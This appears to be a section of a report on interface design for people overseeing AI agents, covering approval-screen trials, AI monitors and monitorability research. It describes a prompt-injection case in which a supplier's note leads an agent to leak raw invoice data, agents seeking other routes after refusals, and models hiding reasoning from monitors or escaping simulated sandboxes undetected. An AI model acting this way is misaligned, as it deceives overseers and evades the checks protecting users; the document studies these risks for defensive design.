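Agents create ambiguities that a cockpit does not, because they write new sentences about situations nobody listed in advance, whereas cockpit mode annunciations come from a fixed list defined in a manual. Mode confusion research can therefore indicate where to look for misreadings of agent outputs, but it can't provide a complete list.

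Airline pilots and people who oversee AI agents share the same human psychology, but they work in different circumstances. Pilots train on a particular type of aircraft, whereas many overseers have had no training. Shome and colleagues found that novices' expectations often did not match how agents worked. But an overseer can usually pause an agent and ask it a question, which a pilot can't do with an autopilot. This helps only if the answer is true and the overseer reads it correctly. If the question is "Is this the live database?", the software that manages the connection is a better source than the agent.

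The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because AI agents and earlier automated systems pose similar problems for overseers, the same remedies will work for both. The Navy's support display drew on radar data, but much of an agent's trace is the agent's own account of its work. A borrowed remedy is therefore most promising when software separate from the agent can supply the facts that the interface displays.

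Some proposals rest on the analogy alone. *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, for instance, analyses scenarios in healthcare and cybersecurity and recommends ecological interface design, which was developed for industrial control rooms and displays the constraints on a process. The analogy is a reason to test this approach on people overseeing agents, but it doesn't show that the approach would work.

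### A trial of four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested several relevant ideas on 80 volunteers. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless.

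Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
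| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed the user's restriction word for word, along with a statement that connected the relevant events, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising the same facts may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the reorganised screen.

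The extra refusals and time would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rarer. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that the rates in the table still apply. Replacing the short description with the last screen would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but it would also cause about 58 more refusals of safe requests and take nearly five more hours, based on the median times. The rates would probably change, though, because people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to check less carefully.

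### Eight requirements

The table lists what the evidence suggests an interface should provide. "Inferred" means the support comes from other kinds of automation, or from studies that found the problem without testing the remedy.

| Requirement | Main evidence | Tested on agents? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that the system never reuses | The reassigned track number on the Vincennes | Inferred | Longer names |
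| The object and environment beside every approval | The GitLab deletion; Hossain and colleagues | Partly: exact details, but not a separate label for the environment | About 7 seconds per decision for exact details |
| The current mode, and who or what changed it | The 747 and MD-88 cases | Inferred | A permanent line that people may stop noticing |
| Trends and changes | The Navy's support display | Inferred | Space for a graph or earlier values |
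| The age of each value | The MD-88 captain's out-of-date reading | Inferred | A time beside every figure |
| What a passed check does not cover | Dissanayake and colleagues | Problem observed, remedy untested | Work to find the gaps, and more to read |
| Assumptions and failed searches | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Assumptions tested with mixed results; failed searches untested | More to read, and possibly false confidence |
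| A limit on requests per overseer | Deadline experiments; Anthropic's planted commands | Inferred | Agents wait, or people review fewer actions |

Permanent names are easy to generate. Ordered pairs from a list of 2,000 distinct words give about four million names, enough for most organisations to avoid reusing one for years. The system should also reject a name that closely resembles one already on the screen. Beside each name, it should show whether a person or an agent is acting, and for whom.

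The mode line should describe the current mode in ordinary words and give the cause of the latest change. After a fallback like Claude Code's, it could read "Asking before each change: switched by the system at 14:10 after three blocked actions". A label alone would not explain why the mode had changed.

When checks pass, a general disclaimer like the one in the silent-defect experiment is much less useful than a statement of which requirements the checks did not test. One participant in that experiment noticed that the supplied example did not mix capital and small letters, tested that requirement and saw the code fail. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems highlight untested requirements, which would point more people to tests like this one.

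A trace tends to describe what an agent did, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users also need to review information the agent looked for and didn't find, and sources it never opened. Failed searches therefore need their own line in the interface. In their recipe task, the agent often failed to scroll through the relevant part of the page. An overseer would learn more from "Read the first screen of this page" than from "Searched the recipe site".

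The limit on requests depends on how long a proper review takes. At 33 seconds per decision, one person could answer about 108 requests an hour without a break. If each agent sent six requests an hour, 18 agents would fill the hour. A limit of nine agents would leave about half the hour for difficult cases and rest. These figures illustrate how to set a limit, but the right number depends on the work.

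The system can stay within the limit by not asking about every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes rules that block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and send only the rest to a person. The rules may sort an action wrongly, however. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that refusals can also create more requests, because agents then look for another route. A follow-up request should therefore show what the overseer has already refused.

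*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in the commercial agents' usability, transparency and user control.

### One approval screen, before and after

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete invoices more than seven years old but keep any that are in dispute. The agent's approval screen reads: "Agent 7 wants to run python3 cleanup.py. All 41 tests pass."

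Both sentences are true. But another agent called Agent 7 was working on a test database this morning, so the overseer may think the script will run there. The screen doesn't show what the script will delete, or that the tests are older than the latest version of the code. A revised screen might look like this:

| Part of the screen | Text |
|---|---|
| Session | marigold-canyon, for the billing team |
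| Your instruction | "Delete invoices over seven years old. Keep any in dispute." |
| Action | Delete 1,204 invoices from the LIVE customer database. No undo. |
| Consequence | The agent chose these invoices by date. It did not read their dispute status. |
| Mode | Asking before each change. The system switched from auto at 14:10, after three blocked actions. |
| Change | Last three batches: 40, 95 and 310 invoices |
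| Age | Invoice count: 2 minutes old. Test results: 3 hours old, from before the latest edit. |
| Tests | 41 pass. None includes a disputed invoice. |
| Not found | No backup from the past 30 days in the two folders the agent searched |
| If you do not answer | The agent waits |

The overseer can now see that the deletion may include disputed invoices, that it affects real customers, and that each batch is much larger than the last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends showing whether an action is reversible and what happens if nobody answers, though this is guidance, not a trial result.

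The new screen has nearly 120 words, up from 11 on the old one, and takes about half a minute to read at 240 words a minute. The designer could save time by showing a value's age only when the value is old, or its trend only when the trend is unusual. But overseers would then have to interpret the absence of a warning, and could misread it, as the Royal Majesty's officers misread the silence of an alarm. The action, the environment and the mode should therefore always be visible.

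The lines also need different sources. The session software can supply the name, mode and times, and a trial run can count the invoices. Deciding what the tests fail to cover takes judgement. Another AI model might write that line and could get it wrong, so the screen should mark it as a model's assessment. Even if the line is correct, the overseer might wrongly conclude that disputed invoices are the only gap.

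### AI readers between the agent and the person

An approval screen that includes a line written by another model already relies on that model to read the agent's work, and scalable oversight adds more such models. A critic looks for faults in the work, a monitor looks for dangerous actions, and a summariser shortens their reports. Suppose a monitor writes, "No unauthorised network connections in steps 1 to 40." A summariser turns this into "The monitor found no unauthorised connections", and the overseer concludes that the whole 400-step run was safe. Both written statements are true, but the summariser left out which steps the monitor had checked, and the overseer took a finding about network connections as evidence of safety in general.

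Distortions can add up over several handovers, just as mix-ups add up over many references. A later reader may catch an earlier mistake, but models that share a weakness may repeat one another's errors.

More people may then read the result. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseers who intervene in real time, developers who watch for longer-term problems, and compliance officers who enforce rules. A finding that is clear to the real-time overseers may reach the compliance officers as a single figure in a monthly report.

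Sometimes the user can't avoid an intermediary. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning models gave users summaries of their reasoning instead of the raw text, and that some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. A user who mistakes a summary for the original may think a detail missing from it never appeared in the model's reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when separate models plan, carry out and evaluate a task, important information can disappear before a person sees any output.

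One remedy is to attach the original scope, source and time to each finding, with a link to the events behind it. If a summariser shortens the finding, its scope, such as "steps 1 to 40 of 400", would still appear beside it. The system should also store the wording at each handover, so that investigators can find where the meaning changed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) takes a similar approach to monitoring a model's reasoning. It describes a chain of five conditions, in which the earliest broken one shows where monitoring first failed.

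Each handover also needs to preserve "unknown" as a separate result. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their approval screen on 120 violations. It raised 107 alerts, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. A summary that showed only alerts would make those six look the same as the seven misses. The monitor returned "unknown" for only two of 120 safe cases, so six of the eight unknown results in this evenly divided sample were violations.

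The researchers warn that reviewers may also trust a summary of the consequences too much. They propose testing whether people notice when a summary is deliberately wrong or incomplete, which their trial did not test.

### Testing what overseers understand

Approvals and refusals are both unreliable measures of understanding. Suppose an overseer refuses the invoice deletion because they mistakenly think it will email every customer. The refusal is the right decision even though they misunderstood the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

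A better test plants situations in which the researchers know the truth, and then asks the overseer what is happening. The invoice request could come with questions such as:

- Which database will this action change?
- What mode is the agent in, and what changed it?
- How old are the test results?
- What have the tests not covered?
- What will happen next if you do nothing?

The first four questions check for wrong-object, wrong-mode, wrong-time and wrong-scope mistakes, and the last tests whether the overseer can predict what comes next. Hossain and colleagues measured comprehension as well as approvals, but their overall score doesn't show which kind of mistake people made.

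The planted cases should include safe requests and some false reports, but few dangerous commands. Anthropic replaced one prompt in each tester's session with a dangerous command that could not run, and did not tell testers which behaviour it was measuring. If it had asked testers one question after they decided whether to approve the command, it would have learned what they thought they were approving.

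Detecting rare misreadings takes many test cases. If overseers misread 2% of cases, a test with 50 independent cases would still produce no misreadings about 36% of the time. It would take about 150 cases without a misreading to rule out a rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. The test also needs to be repeated after important changes to the agent. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory can change from week to week without an official update.

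### Will AI monitors replace human readers?

One objection to this work on displays is that people may soon stop reading them. Anthropic's test supports this for routine commands. The AI classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the human testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

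OpenAI has made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, where the agent can work without asking. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

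This is a good reason not to ask a person about all 720 actions. But the three remaining requests are likely to be unusual, and the user now has time to examine them properly. The monitor can help keep requests within the limit, but the user still needs to know what each request will affect and what the monitor has not checked. Anthropic's test did not show how well people would do with a fuller display.

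AI monitors also miss things. In Anthropic's test, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the classifier and the tester. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of artificial test cases in which an agent went further than it should. Trębacz and colleagues caution that this reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could make such a request look harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

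When a system does more by itself and sends people fewer requests, they get less practice but still have to handle its failures. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Planted situations could provide some of that practice and also test people's understanding.

### If agents' visible reasoning becomes less informative

Another objection is that clear displays will have less to show. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and other research to assess how AI oversight might change. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Both reports come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI),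 which tests models before their release.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December results, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This AISI result applies to models under explicit instructions and doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. OpenAI has reported a more reassuring result, that frontier models had little control over what their reasoning showed.

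Most of the eight requirements do not depend on reasoning text. Software can record the object, environment, mode, times, changes and searches without relying on the model's explanation of its actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. Assumptions are the main exception, because a log of an agent's web searches may not reveal that it assumed a family lives outside Washington state.

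Records of actions have limits too, because an accurate record of what an agent did can leave a monitor, or a person, with a false belief about what it was trying to do. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

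An interface can at least show when reasoning is missing. An overseer might take an empty reasoning panel to mean that a step was simple, when the model may have worked out something difficult without writing it down. A label such as "This model provided no written reasoning for this step" would prevent that misreading, but it would not explain why the agent acted. If a decision depends on knowing the reason, the overseer should be able to withhold permission until there is other evidence of that reason.
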